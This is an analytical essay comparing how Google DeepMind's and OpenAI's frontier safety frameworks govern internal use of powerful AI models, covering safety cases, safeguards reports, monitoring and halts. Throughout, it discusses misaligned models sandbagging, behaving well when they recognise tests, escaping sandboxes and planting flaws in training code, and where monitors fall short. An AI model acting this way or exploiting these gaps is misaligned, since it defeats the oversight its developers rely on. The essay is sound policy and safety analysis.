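A model at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL goes through most of the same procedure as a model at an ML R&D CCL. The largest difference is that the model at the TCL doesn't need a safety case.

| Requirement | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | ML R&D CCLs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to reduce | Significant | Severe |
| Residual risk assessment | Yes, repeated periodically | Yes, with optional updates |
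| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Approval before high-risk internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Whatever Google judges adequate | Level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale, or whatever Google judges adequate |

Google DeepMind promises "periodic" assessments only for the TCL and does not say how often it will do them. The assessments must cover the safety implications of high-risk internal deployments. If one finds that the risk from internal use is unacceptable without further safeguards, the company will apply them, for example by monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk deployments. This is a stronger commitment than in version 3.0, where the company said only that it "may" use such monitoring.

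Oddly, the duty to reassess is clearer at the lower threshold. In practice, a model that can automate AI research will probably have reached the TCL too, so the periodic assessments would apply to it anyway.

There is also an easier way to pass at the TCL. Google DeepMind can accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. A model with no inclination to undermine its developers poses little risk of doing so, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of this at the TCL than it would be from a less capable model. A model reaches this TCL because it may be able to recognise its situation and evade basic oversight, so it could behave well whenever it suspects a test. At a CCL, the model's inclinations are one consideration in judging the safeguards, and a model that seems well-behaved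 gets no separate exemption.

### Further development

The duty to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level applies to external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, "not further development". Google DeepMind can therefore keep training and testing a model at an ML R&D CCL without a safety case.

Some exemption of this kind is necessary, because if staff needed an approved safety case before running a model, they could never gather the evidence for one. They have to run the model to find out whether their safeguards work, and they may have to train it further to make it safer.

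Google DeepMind defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees", which does not seem to include training runs or tests. But models also act during development. In reinforcement learning, a coding agent may run programs and use tools many thousands of times. If it escaped from its sandbox during training, the damage could be as bad as if it had escaped while a researcher was using it.

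Development and deployment can also be hard to tell apart. A researcher who has a model design its successor is clearly automating ML R&D. But if the researcher has the model generate training data for its next version, the company could plausibly call that further development.

The exemption does not cover security. Before Google further develops or deploys a model at an ML R&D CCL, it must secure the model's weights with the recommended protection or other protection it judges adequate.

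Earlier versions were more explicit about stopping development. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, it said its response "may involve" such a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence.

### Misuse capabilities inside the company

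Google DeepMind also has CCLs for models that could help people carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons of mass destruction or manipulate others. For these, it requires residual risk to be acceptable "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Its employees could therefore use a model that greatly assists cyberattacks without an approved safety case, although the security requirements for the model's weights would still apply.

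Google DeepMind says additional safeguards are not necessary for now because its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with the risk that an employee will misuse one of these models. This is plausible for most employees, whom the company knows and can hold responsible. The position is still a change from version 1.0, which suggested monitoring and logging internal use to guard against inappropriate access.

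The reason covers misuse by employees but leaves out the risk that a model misuses its own abilities. Suppose a model reaches the cyber CCL but not the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL or an ML R&D CCL. Google's engineers want it to help build internal security infrastructure, which is one of the company's examples of a high-risk internal deployment. The approval procedure would not apply, because it covers only models at an ML R&D and misalignment level. The model's work on security infrastructure would still deserve a careful review, because the model is very good at breaking into systems.

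### Detecting a level in a model that only staff use

All of this depends on Google DeepMind knowing that a model has reached a level. The company carries out its full test, a critical capability assessment, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new model. This sets no deadline for testing a model that the company never intends to release.

The size of this gap depends on where the model comes from. Google DeepMind treats different versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. After further training, it compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, using information such as size and general benchmark scores. If Google has already released one version of a model, this comparison should show whether an improved internal version is much more capable. Google ties the decision on a new full assessment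 to external deployment, but it would at least have this information.

A model from an entirely new training run has no earlier version for comparison. Google DeepMind could still find out in other ways that it had reached a level:

- The previous model may have reached an alert threshold, which would lead the company to prepare for the next one.
- Researchers may notice that their work is going much faster, which Google DeepMind accepts as evidence for the ML R&D levels.
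- Staff may test the model during development, since the company says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout that process.

Google DeepMind probably does some testing before giving researchers a powerful new model, but it has not committed to a full assessment at that point. It came closer in Version 1.0, when it aimed to repeat its tests at the same intervals of compute and fine-tuning that set the size of its safety buffer. This schedule was tied to training, so it would have covered a model whether or not the company planned to release it.

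A footnote in version 3.1 contains a possible solution. It lets Google DeepMind give a model to a small number of trusted outside testers without the full assessment if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL", with a safety case where one is necessary for a CCL. The footnote covers only external deployments, but the company could apply the same rule to high-risk internal use of an untested model.

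European law might also require earlier testing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that if the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in internal use, companies that have signed its code of practice will have to test those models for their ability to automate AI research and development. It is quite uncertain whether the Act covers internal use.

### Outside reviews

The GovAI author's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favourable overall but does not discuss the switch from "large scale" to "high-risk". Its most relevant criticism is that the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, arguably the most important TCL to get right, is "notably vague". The author can't tell which tests Google DeepMind would use to decide whether a model has reached it. This is a serious problem for internal use, because a model that has reached no ML R&D CCL needs approval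 for high-risk work only if it has reached this TCL.

The review also criticises Google DeepMind for saying that it may involve outside experts "as needed" without explaining when, in what role or with what information. It contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly.

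*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' policies, quoted version 3.0's clause on large-scale internal deployments as evidence. But it gave Google DeepMind only 12% for safety culture and called for more substantial commitments to managing risk.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should provide information about their internal models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Information about usage would help most in judging the current rule, in version 3.1, because it would show outsiders which uses Google DeepMind classifies as high-risk. They suggest that companies could publish these details in model documentation or, to keep sensitive research secret, report them privately to regulators. Version 3.1 requires neither, and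 Google DeepMind says only that it aims to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

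## OpenAI's rule for internal use in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's rule for internal use is harder to identify than Google DeepMind's because no single clause contains it. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI limited release and further development but said little about use by its own staff. Version 2 covers some agents that only staff use and requires safeguards against misalignment in some internal deployments. But OpenAI set that requirement for models that are good at hacking and left it out of the entry for models that are good at AI research.

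### The 2023 beta

The beta put AI research in a category called model autonomy, along with a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself. OpenAI rated each category as low, medium, high or critical. Model autonomy was high if a model could do open-ended machine learning tasks in a production code base that brought it significantly closer to self-improvement. The rating was critical if the model could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. It was also critical if the model could survive and replicate in the wild, or get its own weights past OpenAI's security.

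OpenAI planned to score each model before and after mitigations. A high or critical score before mitigations meant tighter security. The score after mitigations limited what the company could do with the model:

| Score after mitigations | Deploy the model? | Develop it further? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No, except to make it safer |

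Internal use doesn't fit well into either "deployment" or "development" as the beta Preparedness Framework defined them. A footnote defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. If a model writes training code for OpenAI's researchers, the company hasn't released that model, and the code improves its successor. Read literally, the beta allowed OpenAI to use a model with high autonomy for internal research without any safeguards on the model's behaviour, as long as security was tight enough.

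The security measures were meant to stop theft, but they could also have limited internal use. OpenAI said that it might restrict access to a short list of named people and run the model only in restricted environments.

The beta framework had one sentence about misaligned models. For a model with critical capabilities, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that it was aligned enough not to start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found this sentence very frustrating. In his view, meeting the requirement as written would be hard but nearly enough for safety, and OpenAI did not explain how it would determine whether a model met it or how sure it had to be.

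The scoring method was also a poor fit for internal research. OpenAI intended to measure risk after mitigations by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model. In its hypothetical example, a model could buy server space before mitigations but failed to do so afterwards. Losing that ability might be fine for a chatbot, but a company uses a research model for its skill at research engineering, and mitigations that made it fail tests of that skill would make it useless. In version 2, OpenAI called this method "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

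### Which internal models version 2 covers

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. One example in Section 3.2 is any agentic system, "including significant agents deployed only internally", that substantially advances the capability frontier. OpenAI now uses "deployed" for purely internal use, which the beta's definition excluded.

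Before it deploys a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. A new research agent that only staff will use should therefore have a report before they start using it. This is an advantage over Google DeepMind's framework, which requires the full assessment only before the first external deployment. OpenAI may also test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training, if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk during development.

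OpenAI does not define "significant" or "substantial". If it improved an internal agent every two weeks, no single update might be a substantial advance, but after six months the agent could be far more capable than the version OpenAI tested. The company's examples include incremental updates only if their gains are "unexpectedly" significant, so they don't clearly cover steady, predictable progress. The general test should still cover an update that has a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, provided someone applies the test to every update. The Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases.

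In another of its examples, the Preparedness Framework applies again when new deployment conditions make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", which could help when internal uses change. Giving a coding assistant permission to launch OpenAI's training runs could well count as such a condition. Google DeepMind has no comparable rule for an internal use that gradually becomes high-risk.

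### The cybersecurity and self-improvement rows

For each capability threshold, OpenAI lists what it has to do in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". At the High level, the entries are as follows:

| High capability in | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Before external deployment | Not listed |
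| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

Only the cybersecurity row of the table mentions internal deployment. The table lists security controls as the only requirement for a model that is High in self-improvement.

OpenAI includes the cybersecurity entry because a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Most other safeguards depend on keeping the model contained, so it makes sense to worry about misalignment in a model that could break out.

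OpenAI also keeps the self-improvement entry short because it treats High as an early milestone, a time to prepare for Critical. A very good engineering assistant makes researchers faster but leaves them in charge, so on this view the severe danger comes later. That would also explain why the row contains no safeguards for public release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI would be fine with publicly releasing a model at this level once the security controls were in place.

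The problem with this reasoning is that a misaligned model can plant a flaw in code that researchers have asked it to edit, without having to break out of anything. OpenAI is aware of this danger, since its description of the Research Category "Undermining Safeguards" includes models that embed vulnerabilities in safeguards code.

OpenAI's definition of the level also makes the omission odd. A model could hardly help every researcher as much as a capable assistant would unless a large share of them used it, so a model at this level will almost always be in large-scale internal deployment, or about to be. In the row above, OpenAI asks for misalignment safeguards in that same situation.

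Both outside analysts noticed the gap. Stein-Perlman, who otherwise welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment, wrote in a footnote that he tentatively wished self-improvement triggered the same safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out that the framework is inconsistent, since OpenAI's appendix on misaligned models says several of the tracked capabilities pose this risk, but the table requires the safeguards for only one.

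### What a research model needs before staff use it

Suppose OpenAI has a model that is High in self-improvement but not in cybersecurity or biology, and wants all its researchers to use it to write and run training experiments. Version 2 can be read in several ways about what OpenAI must do first.

On the most permissive reading, the table is complete, so OpenAI can give everyone access once it has secured the model's weights. OpenAI evidently thought about misalignment in internal deployments when it wrote the table, so leaving it out of one row looks deliberate, which supports this reading. However, the column contains "guidelines", which need not be a full list of duties.

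Section 2.2 points to a stricter answer. It requires any covered system that crosses a High threshold to have security controls during development and, before deployment, "robust and effective safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. It makes no exception for self-improvement, and section 3.2 treats internal use as a kind of deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, repeats the rule without an exception. On this reading, OpenAI would have to write a Safeguards Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group before the researchers got the model.

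This reading fits the text as a whole better, but it may not require much of OpenAI. OpenAI only has to minimise the risk of severe harm associated with the threshold, and its entry for that risk in the self-improvement row describes preparations for Critical. If High carries no severe risk of its own, the safeguards have nothing to minimise, and OpenAI could say so in a paragraph of the Safeguards Report. A stricter reviewer might reply that High must carry some severe risk, because OpenAI defines High capabilities in general as ones that significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

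OpenAI also requires a misalignment safeguards report for a model that has Long-range Autonomy, one of the Research Categories, and is High in any Tracked Category. A model has Long-range Autonomy if it can carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it. Self-improvement is a Tracked Category, so the requirement would cover research agents that are High in it and work alone for long periods, for which such a report matters most.

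But this appears in a column headed "Potential response", and OpenAI sets no threshold for Long-range Autonomy and no deadline for the report. OpenAI says it will decide on safeguards milestones for internal and external deployment as the category matures, so it apparently had none in April 2025. Stein-Perlman considered this reading and found it too unclear to rely on, partly because OpenAI had not made clear whether or when it would measure abilities in the Research Categories.

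The hypothetical model may be rare. A model that is very good at software engineering will often also be good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI has rated recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. With that rating, the cybersecurity row would require misalignment safeguards regardless of how useful the model was for research.

That row doesn't make clear which models need the safeguards, though. OpenAI mentions Long-range Autonomy when it explains the risk, so Stein-Perlman wondered whether the safeguards were necessary only for models with both abilities. This ambiguity later led to a public dispute. OpenAI also leaves "large-scale" undefined, as Google DeepMind did in version 3.0, so a small research pilot might not count.

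OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses legal requirements, fills part of the gap. It lets OpenAI approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The risks include loss of control, which can result from self-improvement, so a model's research ability matters even if it is bad at hacking. The framework's threshold for severe harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

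However, this second framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI doesn't list those cases or assign particular safeguards to its tiers of loss-of-control risk, so it is unclear from the document which safeguards, if any, a research model needs.

### How strong the safeguards must be

Even where version 2 clearly requires misalignment safeguards, it is vague about how effective they must be. They should "sufficiently minimize" the risk that a misaligned model gets around human control and causes severe harm. OpenAI can show that they do by supporting at least one claim for each plausible route to harm, such as that the model is aligned, monitoring would catch it, or it lacks the access to do damage.

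Stein-Perlman objected that this standard could apply to any dangerous capability level, because sufficiently minimising the risk is always necessary and always enough. He wrote that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's standard of "acceptable" residual risk.

He was more worried about the evidence OpenAI might accept. OpenAI suggests using adversarial testing and the record of earlier deployments, among other evidence, to show that a model is aligned. A scheming model could defeat both by taking catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during the tests. He thought claims about oversight and restricted access could work better, but expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. This objection is particularly relevant to research models, because a model that spends months on a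 company's code needs to succeed only once and has many more chances to act than it had in testing.

Mowshowitz accepted the logic of assuming that a model may be misaligned and then showing why it still could not cause a given harm. But he doubted that the defences would hold, and he thought OpenAI was drawing the wrong lesson from some warning signs. If a model with High capabilities can undermine its safeguards, or is inclined to, the response OpenAI lists is to strengthen its case for the safeguards so that it holds despite that behaviour. Mowshowitz asked why the company would consider releasing such a model at all. He considered control measures reasonable as an extra layer of defence but "madness" as the main plan.

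His argument is mostly about release and needs some adjustment for internal use. OpenAI may have good reason to run a model that undermines its safeguards, since researchers have to study the behaviour to fix it. But studying the model in a sandbox is very different from letting it edit the code that trains the next model, and version 2 of the framework does not distinguish between the two.

### The Critical rule

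At the Critical level, the same rule applies to self-improvement as to the other categories. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not specify them. In section 4.4, OpenAI says it has no Critical models and expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level.

The rule is therefore a placeholder until OpenAI writes the standard. If a model reached the Critical level before then, OpenAI would have to stop development.

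Version 2 would require OpenAI to write a standard and then meet it, although the table entry alone would let the company resume once the standard was written. Under sections 2.2 and 4.2, a Critical system needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Section 4.4 also requires OpenAI's approach to be robust to misaligned models and to malicious people, including its own employees.

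The framework is less clear about what a halt would mean for internal use. The heading of section 4.4 refers to more safeguards "before internal use and further development", but the text under it and the table mention only development. If OpenAI stopped training a Critical model but let its researchers keep using it to design the next one, AI research would continue at the speed that made the model Critical. That would defeat the rule's purpose. OpenAI could fix this by stating that a halt includes use of the model for AI research.

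Mowshowitz also criticized the timing, arguing that mitigations and pauses have to come before a model reaches Critical because afterwards may be too late. Section 4.4 of Version 2 partly addresses this by requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it does not extend the halt to them. The beta was stricter. In one of its example scenarios, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months, and stops training it on the basis of that forecast alone until mitigations are in place.

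The halt will probably also come later for AI research than under the beta. In 2023, an AI that could autonomously find and confirm one large efficiency gain might have counted as Critical, while version 2 requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold acceleration. Mowshowitz thought the old criteria all described abilities well below a superhuman researcher's that were already alarming enough. He also knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at the Critical level, and wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

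Version 2 of the framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

### Comparison with Google DeepMind's rule

| The model | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
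| --- | --- | --- |
| Is new and only for staff | No deadline for a full assessment | Capabilities Report before deployment, if it is a significant agent |
| Greatly accelerates AI research | Residual risk assessment and safety case before high-risk internal deployment | Security controls during development; perhaps a Safeguards Report before deployment |
| Can fully automate AI research | The same, with stronger recommended security | Halt to development until a Critical standard exists, then safeguards that meet it |
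| Is very good at cyberattacks | No approval for internal use on this ground | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment |

The levels in each row are only roughly equivalent, but the two companies clearly worry about different models. If a model is excellent at AI research but poor at hacking, Google DeepMind needs an approved safety case before its staff use it to automate research, while OpenAI may need only good security. For a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at research, OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards before it deploys the model widely among its staff, while Google DeepMind needs no approval unless the model can also evade oversight.

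Google DeepMind's rule is better for the period when models speed up research without fully automating it, because it can cover even a small pilot, while OpenAI's clause on misalignment still depends on scale.

OpenAI is stricter than Google DeepMind once a model can fully automate research. Google DeepMind could keep training the model while staff wrote the safety case, but OpenAI would have to stop training it.

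## What the required documents must contain

Google DeepMind requires an argument that its safeguards are good enough, but says little about what the argument must contain. OpenAI says more about what its two reports must contain, but doesn't ask staff to connect them in an argument. In September 2026, OpenAI described documents that come closer to a safety case, though it wants them before training continues, not specifically before internal use.

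### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind requires little of a safety case beyond an "assessable" argument that the severe risks are acceptable. "Assessable" presumably means that reviewers can check its steps, and everything else is optional. For ML R&D and misalignment, the argument "may be based, for example", on these considerations:

- how effective the safeguards are relative to the model's capabilities
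- what staff know about the model's propensities, meaning what it is inclined to do
- how severe related events have been

The comparison with the model's capabilities matters because a monitor that catches clumsy sabotage may miss a more skilful attempt. Staff who reused last year's monitoring results for a stronger model would have to explain why the results still applied. Google DeepMind doesn't explain what "related events" are, but they probably include earlier cases of misalignment or misuse. A lack of serious incidents would be weak evidence about a model more capable than its predecessors.

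In Google DeepMind's examples for misuse risks, a safety case may also cite the scope of the deployment and what other companies' public models can already do. Leaving out other companies' models for AI research makes sense, since Google's training code is no safer if another company's model could sabotage code too. Scope can still count in the residual risk assessment.

In a footnote to the definition, Google DeepMind cites a 2025 research paper only "for reference", so staff don't have to follow a published template. Their document could be any length, provided reviewers could assess the argument.

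It is also unclear whether each new use of a model needs its own safety case. The glossary ties the safety case to the model's capabilities, while the approval rule concerns the extra likelihood of harm from "the proposed deployment". A safety case for an agent with permission to suggest code would provide little evidence that the same agent is safe with permission to launch training runs, so a new high-risk use should at least require a review of the existing safety case.

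### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's Capabilities Report contains the results of its automated tests and any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets those results. To see the model at its best, testers use its highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds.

These measures mostly address the risk that outsiders will get more out of the model than OpenAI did. With a research agent, OpenAI also has to consider sandbagging by the model itself. OpenAI's listed response is to find a test method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A sign of sandbagging would clearly count as a "noteworthy observation" and could matter more than any of the scores.

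The Safeguards Report should include:

- the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched with the safeguards and security controls that address it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the remaining risk of severe harm
- any notable limitations of the information

The most useful requirement is probably that the report match each route to harm with its safeguards. For example, if an agent could cause harm by weakening the code of its own monitor, the report must name a safeguard that would prevent this, and a reviewer can see immediately if none is listed. Google DeepMind also does threat modelling, but it doesn't require staff to present the results this way.

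For each safeguard it chooses, OpenAI also picks a way to measure it and an "efficacy threshold", the result the safeguard has to achieve. If staff set the threshold before they run the tests, they can't later decide that a disappointing result was good enough. OpenAI doesn't say when staff must set the threshold, and doesn't list it among the things the report should include.

OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because many can be reused. Reuse would save a lot of work when a new chatbot resembles the last one. It is riskier for internal agents, because their access may grow from one deployment to the next while the safeguards stay the same.

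### Five claims against a misaligned model

OpenAI gives its staff five claims to choose from for each route by which a misaligned model could cause severe harm.

| Claim | Possible safeguards | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of autonomous capability: the model can't carry out the harm by itself | None, since this depends on the model's abilities | Tests of Long-range Autonomy show that it can't act alone in the way the threat requires |
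| Value alignment: the model avoids harmful actions even without instructions | Training in values that carry over to new situations; methods that detect or suppress deception inside the model | Red teams fail to provoke harmful actions; earlier deployments show no significant failures |
| Instruction alignment: the model follows instructions, and these rule out the harm | Training to follow instructions; a specification that excludes the routes to harm | The model does as instructed in large-scale use or realistic tests |
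| System oversight: people and AI monitors detect and stop the harm | Monitors, human approval, readable reasoning, logs that nobody can edit | Monitors catch a deliberately hostile agent; staff act on alerts before significant harm occurs |
| System architecture: the model lacks the access it would need | Limits on internet use, tools, credentials, files and memory | Red teams attack the protections; "canary" tests show whether the model can get past simpler versions of them |

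OpenAI says these examples are illustrative and not a definitive checklist. Many of the techniques need more research. OpenAI wrote the table for models at the High level, so the same evidence might not suffice for a Critical model.

The evidence for system oversight is the most concrete. Red teams may train a hostile agent or play one themselves, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for a model to misbehave on its own. They test whether the monitors would catch bad behaviour, however rare, so the results are also less affected by a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

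One of the safeguards is that the model gives people a faithful account of its reasoning, but none of the suggested tests checks whether it does. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could do very well against a red team's agent that writes down its sabotage plans, but much worse against a model that carries out sabotage without writing down its plans.

### The September 2026 guidelines

OpenAI set these requirements for documents that precede deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required much earlier, "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Buhl and colleagues had argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

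OpenAI described its guidelines as early ones and full safety cases as an aspiration. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the post, the documentation should cover these technical safeguards:

- Alignment training: people and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents find and repair flawed training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
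- Containment: several layers of security protect both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it, and red teams keep looking for weaknesses. OpenAI keeps tamper-proof records of what agents do in reinforcement learning, in tests and in internal deployments.
- Monitoring: monitors should catch nearly all misaligned behaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

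Monitoring for known types of behaviour does not cover failures that nobody has seen before. This is a practical limitation, because OpenAI staff had found new kinds of failure earlier in 2026 when they used a model for long-running tasks.

The operational guidelines cover how people write and check the document. After it is finished, another staff member writes a "dissent report", identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond before the safety case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the document's claims. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

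IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that OpenAI wants the leaders responsible for a training run to be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers. Such tracing is particularly relevant to AI research, where a misaligned model could affect its successors long after the company stopped using it.

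After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI reportedly wants researchers to look for the cause in the training process. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or run the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often the behaviour returns. Employees should get regular updates and be able to request the original records. OpenAI would notify affected third parties as soon as possible, and publish its findings and the resulting improvements after the investigation.

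Google DeepMind exempts further development from its rule, whereas these guidelines apply to frontier training runs. An OpenAI model would normally go through such a run before researchers used it, so the document could contain much that is relevant to internal use. But a safety case for a training run mainly has to show that the model won't escape or become misaligned during training, and needn't show that the finished model is safe to use on the company's code. In November 2026, OpenAI listed alignment tests and close monitoring as precautions for internal deployment.

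### A worked example

Suppose a company has a coding agent that has already sped up AI progress enough to reach acceleration level 1 in Google DeepMind's framework. The agent also helps researchers enough to count as High in self-improvement under OpenAI's framework, but it isn't good enough at hacking to reach a cybersecurity level under either framework. The company now wants to let the agent design and launch training experiments by itself for all the company's researchers.

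| Company | Document | Minimum contents | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Residual risk assessment | How well the safeguards work against the risk, and what risk remains | Which factors staff must consider; how much risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case | An assessable argument that the severe risks have come down to an acceptable level | Its structure and evidence; whether later uses need a new one |
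| OpenAI | Capabilities Report | Results of automated tests and noteworthy observations | Whether the agent is "significant" enough to need a report |
| OpenAI | Safeguards Report, on the stricter reading of version 2 | Routes to harm with matching safeguards, their efficacy, remaining risk, limitations | Whether OpenAI must write one at all; whether it must cover misalignment |
| OpenAI | Training documentation under the September guidelines, if the agent goes through more frontier reinforcement learning | Alignment training, containment and monitoring, followed by a dissent report | How much it has to cover the agent's use after training |

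Google DeepMind clearly has more duties for an agent that launches training experiments without people, because this is a good example of automating ML R&D. OpenAI's duties depend on how one reads version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and perhaps on whether the agent also has Long-range Autonomy.

Even on the permissive reading, OpenAI would still have some paperwork and human review. Its High security standard includes threat models for attacks from inside and outside the company, as well as records of changes to its systems. Under this standard, more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI designed these controls for security, but they could also stop the agent from altering an important system without review. They would help less if OpenAI didn't count training code as critical infrastructure.

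A convincing document would have to address the risk that the agent plants a subtle flaw in training code. The company could hardly claim that an agent which runs experiments by itself lacks autonomous capability, and it can't deny the agent access to the code it is supposed to edit. Restricted access would work better against an escape, especially since the agent isn't very good at hacking.

Evidence of alignment would help, but the agent might behave differently when it recognised a test, so the document would have to rely mostly on oversight. To test that oversight, a red team could have a hostile version of the agent hide flaws in realistic training code and measure how many the monitors and engineers caught.

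Suppose the monitors caught 95% of an agent's attempts to get flaws through. If the company withdrew the agent after the first confirmed attempt, it would have a 5% chance of getting at least one flaw through before then, even if it kept trying. If engineers treated each flaw as an ordinary bug and let the agent carry on, about five of its first hundred attempts would succeed. The detection rate therefore means little unless the document also explains what staff do after an alert. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes the monitors are equally likely to catch every attempt, and a capable agent might learn which flaws they miss.

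OpenAI asks for evidence that monitors have a high detection rate but gives no figure, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify a measure. Either company could therefore present a 95% detection rate as a success, but a reviewer would have to decide whether it was enough for code that trains the next model.

### What safety-case specialists ask for

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety-case specialists expect a structured argument, an assessment of how confident the developer can be in it, and a process that lasts from early development until the system is retired. They often draw the argument as a diagram showing which claims depend on which evidence.

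Neither company requires its staff to set out an argument in this much detail. OpenAI comes closer to requiring explicit claims, since it offers five and asks for each route to harm to be matched with safeguards. But its table links claims to safeguards and safeguards to tests without explaining why good test results would show that a claim is true. Feakins and colleagues criticise another AI safety case for the same omission. It gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Google DeepMind asks for an argument but not for separate claims, so a reviewer may have to work out what the claims are.

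Neither framework calls for writers to state their confidence. The 95% detection rate in the example shows how the monitors did against the red team. The company might be very unsure whether the monitors would do as well against the agent itself, and a specialist would want the document to explain how unsure and why.

Counter-evidence matters because staff who have to argue that a model is safe may look mainly for reasons to believe it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case should involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so the criticism applies to how AI developers use safety cases, not to the method itself.

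OpenAI's reports can include some unfavourable evidence, in the "noteworthy observations" and in the section on limitations. OpenAI also gives examples of behaviour that would count against instruction alignment, such as trying to escape a container or lying to please a user. Google DeepMind says that incidents and a model's propensities may indicate higher risk, but it doesn't require a section on evidence against the safety case.

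The September guidelines partly address the specialists' complaint that AI developers leave safety arguments until the end. Starting before training continues lets staff change the training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI could have this problem if one team wrote about training, another wrote the Safeguards Report, and nobody checked whether the two relied on the same assumptions.

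OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a more detailed rule for keeping documents current, though the framework covers only some internally deployed models. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report as appropriate if it has reason to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include further training that changes a model's capabilities and new integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase the risk. The coding agent's new permission to launch experiments could be such an integration. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

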